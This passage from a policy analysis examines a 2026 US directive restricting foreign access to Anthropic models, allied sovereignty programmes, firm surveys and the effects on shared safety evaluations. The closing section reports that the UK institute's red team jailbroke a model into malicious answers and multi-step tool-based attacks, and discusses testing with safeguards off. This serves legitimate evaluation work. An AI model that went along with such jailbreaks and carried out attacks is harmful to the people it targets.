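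Anthropic's new privacy policy is unlikely to have been a response to the directive, because the company published it on 8 June, four days before the directive, according to PPC Land. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the identity checks apply to a "small subset of users" flagged for possible violations and are unrelated to Fable or Mythos. The article dates the details of the checks to 17 June, after the directive, so Anthropic may have adjusted them in response. But Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts, which excludes business plans and the platform through which companies' software reaches the models.

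As far as the public record shows, Anthropic restored Fable 5 without a general nationality check. Another order like the one of 12 June would raise the same practical problem, at least for business customers.

### How the law works

Lutnick's "is informed" letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

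The letter covered ordinary exports and deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. Giving Claude's weights to a Canadian employee in San Francisco would probably count as a deemed export. The dispute is over whether it is also an export when a Canadian customer types a question and gets an answer.

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule excluded merely "potential access" to technology from what counts as a release.

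The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer the model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that humans can hardly read. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

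Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon might itself be technology, since the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would justify controls on certain dangerous answers, but it fits the letter less well because Lutnick required a licence for the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

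In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items already under its rules. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. If the bill became law, a future cutoff would have a much firmer legal basis than the June directive had.

Sanctions law is another way to restrict model access. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act suits a service like this better than export-control law does because it covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the private "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on information technology would not help much, since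 it concerns imports and foreign adversaries.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled. Allies can take little comfort from that uncertainty, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer recommends that other companies consider doing the same.

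The procedure also gives allies little protection. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and that this one had no interagency review. The diplomats who deal with London and Paris therefore had no guaranteed chance to object before Lutnick cut those allies off.

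### What Washington got from Anthropic

Anthropic promised more than Lutnick's three points suggest. It would give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would provide staff to work beside government testers and significant computing power for government testing and research. It would also tell officials about major jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication.

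Anthropic said its commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. In an essay published days before the directive, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the company would have offered anyway.

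Still, the company's treatment fits the definition of coercion, whatever the safety case for it. Lutnick described the result in similar terms in September, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

Washington's gains from the settlement included information, much of it about other countries. The US government may now receive a report about a British company that misuses Claude, or is attacked by someone who does, before the British government hears of it. The settlement therefore strengthened the panopticon effect while removing the cutoff.

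### Requests in place of orders

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It shared the names of its first partners with the government and called the restriction a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models, and one said that partner lists would need explicit government approval. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House would approve companies through Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

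Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, since a company can make its own decision while knowing the consequences of making the wrong one. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, and Kessler's answer supports that reading.

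In early August the administration completed the framework the June executive order called for, but kept it private. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. Even the developer's own employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. The framework leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release, so it does not cover an ally running open weights on its own machines.

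Allies could not find out what access the White House's AI framework would give them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, AISI had already gone without access to Mythos 5.1.

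### What allies asked for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, within days of the directive. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would not give those allies the restricted models. At the summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models. The list he approved ten days later included no foreign organisations.

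A trusted-partner scheme could be a sensible safety measure, since a government that fears misuse has good reason to start with users it can vet. Anthropic had done much the same with Glasswing. The scheme could also be an effective way to extract concessions. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, the think tank that also published Reiners, warns that access would become a privilege for Washington to grant or remove at will, with allies scrambling for a place on the list. Which purpose the scheme served would depend on the conditions for access. Requiring partners to secure the computers that run the model would address misuse, while requiring them to buy American cloud services or go easy on American companies would not. No published account of the Evian talks sets out any conditions.

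NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. An official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, formerly NATO's head of cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected the talks to happen on the sidelines. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was reorganising, sent nobody. Europeans were frustrated and wanted access, but the reporting does not describe an American demand.

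The EU made its most direct attempt to bargain for access over Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain that relies less on China. Washington needs European help, particularly to weaken China's hold on critical minerals. France at first objected to EU membership, but gave way in late June after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, which might have restricted ASML's sales of chipmaking machines. Viola's top request, according to Reiners, was for guaranteed access to both chips and models, but he did not get even an informal guarantee.

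Viola signed anyway. Europe had something Washington wanted and used it to protect ASML, but could not also get a promise of access to models. Nothing in Reiners's account suggests that Washington threatened to withhold models unless the EU joined, so this was a failed attempt to bargain for access rather than coercion. By declining to promise access, the administration kept the option of using it as leverage later.

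Public reports may well miss real demands, as Drezner's warning about well-publicised cases suggests. Governments usually prefer to press allies in private, and an ally that gives in has little reason to announce it. The record from Evian, Ankara and Brussels is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a demand, but stronger evidence that nobody made a large one, because frustrated European officials were talking freely to reporters throughout.

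### What the United Arab Emirates agreed to

The clearest example of a friendly state making concessions to get American AI comes from the Gulf and mostly concerns chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, partly because it feared the chips would end up in China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 agreed as part of the deal to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

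In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE committed to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to G42.

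This was partly an ordinary bargain, since the UAE's leaders wanted the campus and the country received a lot in return. But Washington had created the restriction that it then relaxed. The terms on removing Chinese equipment and guarding against diversion directly addressed the security concern, but the term on financing American data centres did not. The financing term shows the administration was willing to ask for economic benefits when it controlled access to computing power, and it is the best evidence that a trusted-partner scheme for models could acquire similar conditions.

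The UAE is an imperfect comparison for European allies. It has enormous sums to invest and was asking for new capacity, whereas Britain and France mainly wanted to keep or regain a service they had already begun to use. The UAE could also turn to Chinese technology, which gave Washington a reason to reach a deal.

### Cutoffs that companies chose, and a court's email

Developers limited access by country well before any government ordered them to. In June 2024, OpenAI told Chinese users that it would block their API traffic from July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI were offering those customers free usage or help switching to the Chinese companies' models. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on China to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for anything in exchange, so both cases were denials of access.

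OpenAI's block shows how quickly a domestic supplier can turn a foreign cutoff into a sales opportunity. China already had several developers with models to sell and a government that wanted people to use them. Most American allies have fewer developers and less computing power, so their suppliers could not respond on the same scale.

In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, under the same emergency-powers law that it could one day apply to AI models. In May, news outlets reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its contract. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

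The case involved email rather than AI, and the sanctions targeted named people. But Washington was openly trying to change the court's behaviour, something it was not doing to allies in June 2026. The court's response also fits the first two links of the argument, because it feared a cutoff and then moved work to another supplier. However, replacing an office suite is much easier than replacing a leading AI model.

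Chinese curbs on access are less well documented. In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing were both tightening control over frontier models, and that governments wanted a say in when developers release them and who may use them. Beijing had not stopped open releases by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. There is no Chinese counterpart to the June directive, which abruptly withdrew a model that foreigners were already using, and such a withdrawal would not work on a model with open weights.

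### A clumsy safety measure or a usable lever

Reiners thinks the June order was too self-destructive to be coercion, and adds that export controls were the only tool the administration had. Officials also understand that cutoffs drive buyers away, and in 2025 they relaxed chip controls on China because they reasoned that scarcity would only give Huawei the market. Rasser's account supports this reading, although he is more critical of the government. He thinks it used blunt tools because it has no trusted process for judging a model's risks, and he proposes a new agency with proportionate remedies and eventual mutual recognition with allies.

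Granados Hernández sees more of a strategy, in which Washington, disappointed by chip controls, is extending control to the models and making itself the gatekeeper. European politicians drew a similar conclusion. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

The two sides are partly describing different dates. The order of 12 June was a poor tool of coercion because it hit Americans as hard as foreigners. By 26 June the government had a much better one, a list of approved customers that Lutnick could change whenever he wanted. With the list, the government could allow access to an American power company and refuse it to a French one without checking any user's nationality.

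The list of approved users works well only for a model with few customers. Fable 5 has too many users to approve one by one. Anthropic earns a third of its revenue abroad and would lose a good part of that if it closed Fable 5 to Europe, while withholding Mythos from a European ministry costs it almost nothing by comparison. Reiners's argument that cutting off access is self-destructive is therefore strong for mass-market models but weak for the specialised models that allies most want for cyber defence. Open-weight substitutes are also furthest behind in that area.

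Reiners, too, is wary of Washington. He writes that it wants allies to be loyal to American technology while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient, and that controls have tightened since the G7 summit. He and Granados Hernández disagree mostly about what the administration intended in June, which matters less for an ally's planning than what a future administration could do with the same tools.

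For access to work as a lever, the target must also believe that it will lose access if it refuses and keep it if it concedes. The June cutoff made the first easy to believe but did much less for the second, because access was withdrawn and restored within eighteen days for reasons that allies had no part in, and Lutnick reserved the right to withdraw it again. Chatham House calls this approach volatile. Such frequent reversals frighten allies but give them little reason to think that a concession would secure lasting access.

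How often cutoffs happen will depend partly on which standard officials apply. Hoefer distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic argued along these lines in its defence in June. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models have it. This standard would cover nearly every leading model. It is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what other models can do. Hoefer also makes a serious argument for it, which is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The government has not published which standard it uses.

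In the rough calculation from Clayton and colleagues' model, which used invented figures, an ally would do equally well by staying or leaving if it had an 83% chance of being cut off. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 176 days between 12 June and 5 December 2026, or about 10%. If the chance of being cut off were also 10%, an ally that stayed would keep 97 of its 100 units, compared with 75 if it left. Large demands in return for access, like those Washington attached to the UAE's chips, could make leaving the better choice.

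## Whether allies are moving to domestic models

Since June 2026 allied politicians have spoken often about their dependence on American AI, but the few measurements of actual use, most of them from Germany, show almost no move to domestic models. The best evidence of a move is which models ministries and firms use for their work. Speeches are weak evidence because they don't commit a government to anything. Budgets are stronger evidence, although governments sometimes announce the same money twice or never spend it, and signed contracts are stronger still because they are harder to reverse.

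### Statements after the cutoff

European politicians reacted within days. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, said that "the AI war has already begun", according to European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’*, and a European Commission spokesperson spoke of an urgent need for tech sovereignty. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, a July commentary on how ad hoc American controls could help China, as their source for his warning.

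The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, proposed more European digital autonomy in its note *Dependence Day* (15 June 2026). The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, asked for an AI Sovereignty Summit and told policymakers to build European alternatives. Its members would sell those alternatives, so they would probably have asked for much the same without a cutoff.

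Some allies wanted firmer access to American models instead. At the end of June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Austria had asked the EU to look into hosting Anthropic inside the bloc. Servers in Vienna would not have been enough on their own, because the June licence requirement also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Italy signed a joint statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, according to Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* notes that the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea had been members of the initiative since December 2025. EU officials kept pressing for Anthropic's strongest model and had it by September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most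 powerful model, three months later* (2026).

These reactions only partly support the argument's first step, that cutoffs make allies want domestic models. The June cutoff made allies want a secure supply, and a domestic model is only one way to get it. The Decoder reported that some European researchers called for huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

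### Programmes that came before June

Most of the allies' well-known programmes began before the cutoff, so it cannot have caused them. France and Germany held a Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 (Burwell and Propp, 2026). In February 2026, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security described many countries as already hedging against the chance that the United States would restrict access (CNAS, 2026). The European Commission presented the EU's technology sovereignty package a few days before the directive (Szczepanski, 2026), so the package was not a response to it, although it looks like one.

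| Ally | Programme | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU | InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion | February 2025 |
| UK | £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 | By January 2026 |
| UK | Sovereign AI Unit, £500 million to invest in domestic firms | Set up in 2025, investing since April 2026 |
| UK | AI hardware plan, £1.1 billion | June 2026 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for AI computing | April 2024 |
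| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI up to 2030 | November 2024 |
| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion for AI in the 2026 budget, triple the year before | November 2025 |

The British hardware plan is the only one whose timing suggests a possible response to the directive. It came out in the same month, but a £1.1 billion plan takes longer than a fortnight to prepare, and £750 million of it is for a national supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British firms is also training an open-weight national model for release in late 2026, and the trade press was reporting on the project by 9 June. Britain has done this without an explicit digital sovereignty strategy, according to a July briefing from the House of Lords Library.

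The amounts in the table are not comparable. InvestAI's €200 billion is a target, and private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. Japan's figure covers chip factories as well as AI. South Korea's is a one-year budget, while Britain's computing funding is spread over several years.

The most systematic record is CNAS's index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Governments began 51 of them in the second half of 2025, the busiest six months on record, and 41 in the first half of 2026. The busiest period ended more than five months before the directive.

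The index grew quickly between its two editions, partly because the researchers added older projects they had missed. It held 139 projects when CNAS first published it in April 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's creators. By August it held 45 more, but the researchers had found only 41 projects from the first half of the year, so at least four of the additions were older. The data also stop in June. Any later wave of new projects would appear in the figures for the second half of 2026, which CNAS has yet to publish.

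On the first link, the evidence is that allies wanted alternatives well before anyone cut them off, and that the cutoff gave them a better argument for having them. Brookings describes the embargo as adding fuel to a "long-running fire", which seems about right. No one has shown that the June cutoff led an ally to start or expand a large programme, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Whom governments hire

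Contracts show whether a sovereign project reduces dependence on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the April edition of the index, about 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company. In the August update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the share with a foreign partner had fallen to 63%. American companies were still involved in four-fifths of those projects, or about half of all projects.

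The fall from about 70% to 63% is the index's best sign of a move away from foreign suppliers. Roughly half of the projects added since January have no foreign partner that CNAS could identify. But most of that period came before the directive, and a project without a foreign partner can still depend on foreign technology.

The phone company SK Telecom led the development of A.X K1, a South Korean model from December 2025, with government support. Every partner listed in the model's entry in the CNAS index is Korean. The developers wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", but they trained A.X K1 on H200 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly replaces one dependence on American companies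 with another.

The swap still has some value, since installed chips keep working after an export ban. Governments seem to have reached the same conclusion, as infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months.

Spending is much more concentrated than one would expect from the number of projects. Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed. The United Arab Emirates and Japan alone had over two-thirds of it in the April edition and nearly two-thirds in the August edition. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent, so even the top countries' figures overstate what exists.

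Most governments that want a national model adapt someone else's. Of the 25 projects that disclose which open-weight model they started from, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. By June 2026, governments were also backing 21 models trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS attributes the increase partly to fear of losing foreign suppliers. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

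A small model can still be the right choice for some work. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents that it needed to keep in Switzerland. The job didn't require a leading model, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does it better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models.

### What a dependent state can afford

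Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no dependent state can train models at the pace of the leaders, but that most can afford to run good open-weight models domestically. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal unit for leading developers in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion. The chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive.

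Even the EU would struggle to pay these prices. InvestAI is meant to fund four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site that already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster at a leading developer draws 25 to 35 times as much.

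Other options cost far less. Woodward and Rogoyski's order-of-magnitude estimates are tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, less than $10 million for adapting an open-weight model to a national language, and tens of millions a year for an independent team to test models.

A country that doesn't mind being behind can also train a model from scratch cheaply. SK Telecom's consortium used at most 1,536 chips for about 73 days of A.X K1's main training, or no more than 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost at most $5 million to $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large leading model to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A country like South Korea can therefore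 easily train domestic models, but not ones that could replace Claude or GPT in the hardest work.

One of the three objections they answer is that allies have little to fear from export controls on models, because knowledge leaks and open-weight models spread. They reply that even controls that eventually fail may fail slowly, and a country suffers if it goes a year or two without the best models. This reply is much more convincing for cyber defence than for translation or office work.

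Another objection is that AI's cyber capabilities may level off, in which case last year's model would remain good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome a plateau but think it unwise to plan on one. In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier.

The last objection, and the hardest of the three to settle, is that the June 2026 cutoff was an aberration that commercial pressure will keep Washington from repeating. The reply is that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown it works. The evidence offered is the review of new models before release and reports of government approval over customers. Those arrangements may make another sudden cutoff less likely, because officials who can delay a model before launch have less need to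 withdraw it afterwards. But an ally would be little better off if the model never reached it at all.

They recommend keeping a backup, as a hospital keeps a generator while staying on the grid. Organisations would have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and one open-weight model that they can run domestically and practise switching to. They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. The United States follows part of this advice itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

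### The American argument that sovereignty is a trap

Eleven days after the directive, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay against the idea that every country should own its computers, data and models. Helberg imagines forty governments each funding a national champion to do the same work, in markets too small for any of them. All would copy last year's technology while American firms invented the next generation. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity" and recommends "innovation sovereignty", in which trusted partners specialise and each contributes something new.

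His main example is 5G. The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that ran on top of it.

The argument is strong against a country that wants to train its own rival to Claude, and the cost figures support it. It is much weaker against a government running an open-weight model on its own machines, which duplicates very little. The 5G example also describes an easier situation, because American carriers could choose among suppliers from Sweden, Finland and South Korea, none of which had ever cut them off. An ally that wants one of the best closed models has to buy from companies that are all subject to US government authority.

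Chavez makes a related objection in Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Helberg's reasoning comes from business strategy, where copying a rival destroys profits, but a government may build something that will never be profitable because it wants bargaining power and a fallback for when the usual supply stops. Helberg's essay doesn't mention the cutoff.

Chavez also finds that the administration contradicted itself. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments that they could have "sovereign models" under their own control by buying American technology. In June the Commerce Department showed that it could withdraw such technology, and the State Department called sovereignty a trap. None of the three told allies what would protect their access. CNAS concludes that no country, even a close ally, will accept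 full dependence on American AI, and that Washington would do better to make access predictable.

### What firms use

The best measurement of use after the cutoff comes from *KI aus China* (2026), a phone survey conducted for Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Between 6 July and 16 August 2026, interviewers called 603 companies with at least 20 employees and asked those that used AI which applications they used. Companies could give more than one answer.

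| Application | Developer's home | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 70% | 76% |
| Microsoft Copilot | United States | 28% | 35% |
| Google Gemini | United States | 22% | 28% |
| Llama | United States | | 8% |
| Claude | United States | | 3% |
| DeepSeek | China | | 2% |
| Qwen | China | | 1% |
| Mistral | France | | 0% |

If the cutoff had started a move to European models, Mistral, the leading European developer, should have gained customers. None of the 603 companies in the sample reported using its models. Assuming half of them used AI, up to about 1% of German AI users could be Mistral customers and the sample could still have missed them by chance. Even a share that small would not indicate a move to European models.

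The rise in ChatGPT's share is weaker evidence than it looks. Bitkom compares one summer with the next, so most of the increase may have come before June, and a small drop afterwards would not show. The survey also counts the companies that use each application, not how much they use it, so a company that moved half its work from ChatGPT to another application would still count as a ChatGPT user. But it would have named the other application too, and hardly any company named a European or Chinese model.

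Low use of Claude in Germany may explain much of the calm. The table shows that only 3% of German companies that used AI used Claude, so the June cutoff interrupted very few of them. ChatGPT kept working throughout. For a German manager, reading that the directive had affected someone else's supplier was much less alarming than having their own software stop would have been.

A larger survey found the same lack of urgency. In July 2026 the ifo Institute, a Munich economic research institute, asked 5,600 German firms about American cloud services, software and AI together. According to European Cloud (2026), a website that summarises the results, 88% of the firms used such services and 31% called themselves strongly dependent, but only 32% saw their dependence as very risky. Of the firms aware of the risks, 42% planned to do nothing about them. Those that acted mostly chose cheap steps, such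 as switching to a European or open-source product.

German firms had known about their dependence for some time, but awareness alone had not led them to switch. ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty*, based on a survey of about 1,100 companies in September 2025, reported that dependence on non-European suppliers of generative AI was strong and had grown since 2024.

Some large companies have taken more precautions. Siemens, Renault and Orange use several AI providers, according to Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers*, which says the restrictions sped up a shift that had already begun. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that other European businesses openly argued against buying local on grounds of efficiency.

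Clayton and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this pattern, because each firm considers only its own risk. The ifo researchers also think firms cannot solve the problem alone, and call for coordinated public investment in computing, energy and procurement.

The German evidence up to mid-August 2026 counts against the second link, that the wish for alternatives becomes real substitution. It covers only one country and the first two months, and many companies are tied to contracts that run for a year or longer. France and South Korea have better-known developers of their own, so firms there may behave differently. Still, within days of OpenAI's announcement in 2024, Chinese companies were offering to help its customers switch, so two months is long enough for some switching to appear where firms are eager to leave.

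### Whether allies are turning to Chinese models

Allies could also give up American models without building their own. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries that turn away from American AI will likely choose Chinese products. Two weeks after the cutoff, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

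Price gives allies a reason to switch models that is unrelated to coercion. According to Gordon (2026) in Fortune, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about fourteen times as much. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and further behind in cyber skills.

Chinese open-weight models have gained share on OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, but its figures don't show how much of the traffic comes from allied countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, put these models at under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and at about 61% among its top models in 2026. The change came too early for the directive to have caused it. Chinese models already held four of the top five places in early June, according to Sureka's summary of a Financial Times report.

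Bitkom's figures of 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen differ sharply from OpenRouter's because the two measure different things. OpenRouter counts tokens, and one programmer whose coding agent runs all night can use more of them than a whole office that writes emails with ChatGPT. Bitkom asked ordinary companies which applications they knew they used, and some may unknowingly run a Chinese model inside a product they bought from someone else.

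Startups offer another hint that price matters more than fear. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an industry letter which reports that nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Most of those founders used American hosting companies or their own hardware. The letter was part of a lobbying effort against restrictions on such models, which gave its writers a reason to stress the models' popularity. Still, American startups have moved to open weights in large numbers even though they have less to fear from an order against foreigners than Europeans do.

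Allied governments have mostly avoided Chinese models for their national projects. CNAS finds national projects built on Chinese models in six countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. The list includes no EU member, nor Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the internet company Naver, one of the country's strongest developers, from its national model competition because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry required a model that was Korean throughout.

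The supply of Chinese models looked uncertain in the summer. In July, China was reportedly considering export controls on its most advanced models (Jamison, 2026, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*). That month, the US government was also weighing controls on Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging it to keep them available (TechRepublic, 2026, *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*). Neither government had stopped new Chinese releases by November.

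Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so one such installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and a ministry with many users would need several. Any G7 government could easily afford that, but a hospital or a small supplier is unlikely to buy an installation for an emergency that may never happen.

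## What cutoffs have done to shared evaluations

In September 2026 AISI, the UK's testing body, lost early access to some new American models. The loss came directly from American developers and the White House. It can't have come from allies replacing American models with their own, as the third link of the argument supposes it would, because they had hardly begun to do so. Officials had apparently reversed most of the loss by mid-October.

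### What an outside evaluator needs

Evaluators need time with a model before launch, a version with its safeguards switched off, and technical help from the developer.

AISI's work on Fable 5 shows that evaluators can need more than an afternoon to find a model's more serious weaknesses. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a model's safeguards), described the results on launch day in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Within a few hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools.

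More time also allows more attempts, which makes the results more reliable. The AI Security Institute usually gives a model ten attempts at its main simulated attack. If a model succeeds three times, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow that range to between 22% and 40%. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at about $85 for two of Anthropic's older models, so ninety more would cost less than $8,000. Testing is probably limited more by staff and the number of days before launch than by money.

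A test after launch can still find problems. But by then the developer can no longer fix them before customers, including some attackers, have the model (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

Evaluators who can't test a model with its safeguards off may measure the wrong model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with identical weights and different safeguards. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, most interfaces pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), all of the company's cyber capability tests triggered the filters, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore measured cyber skills on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. An evaluator with ordinary access to Fable 5.1 would have learned very little about what the underlying model could do for someone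 who got past the filters.

Evaluators also need the version with safeguards, because most attackers will face that one. Ideally they get both versions, so they can tell how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

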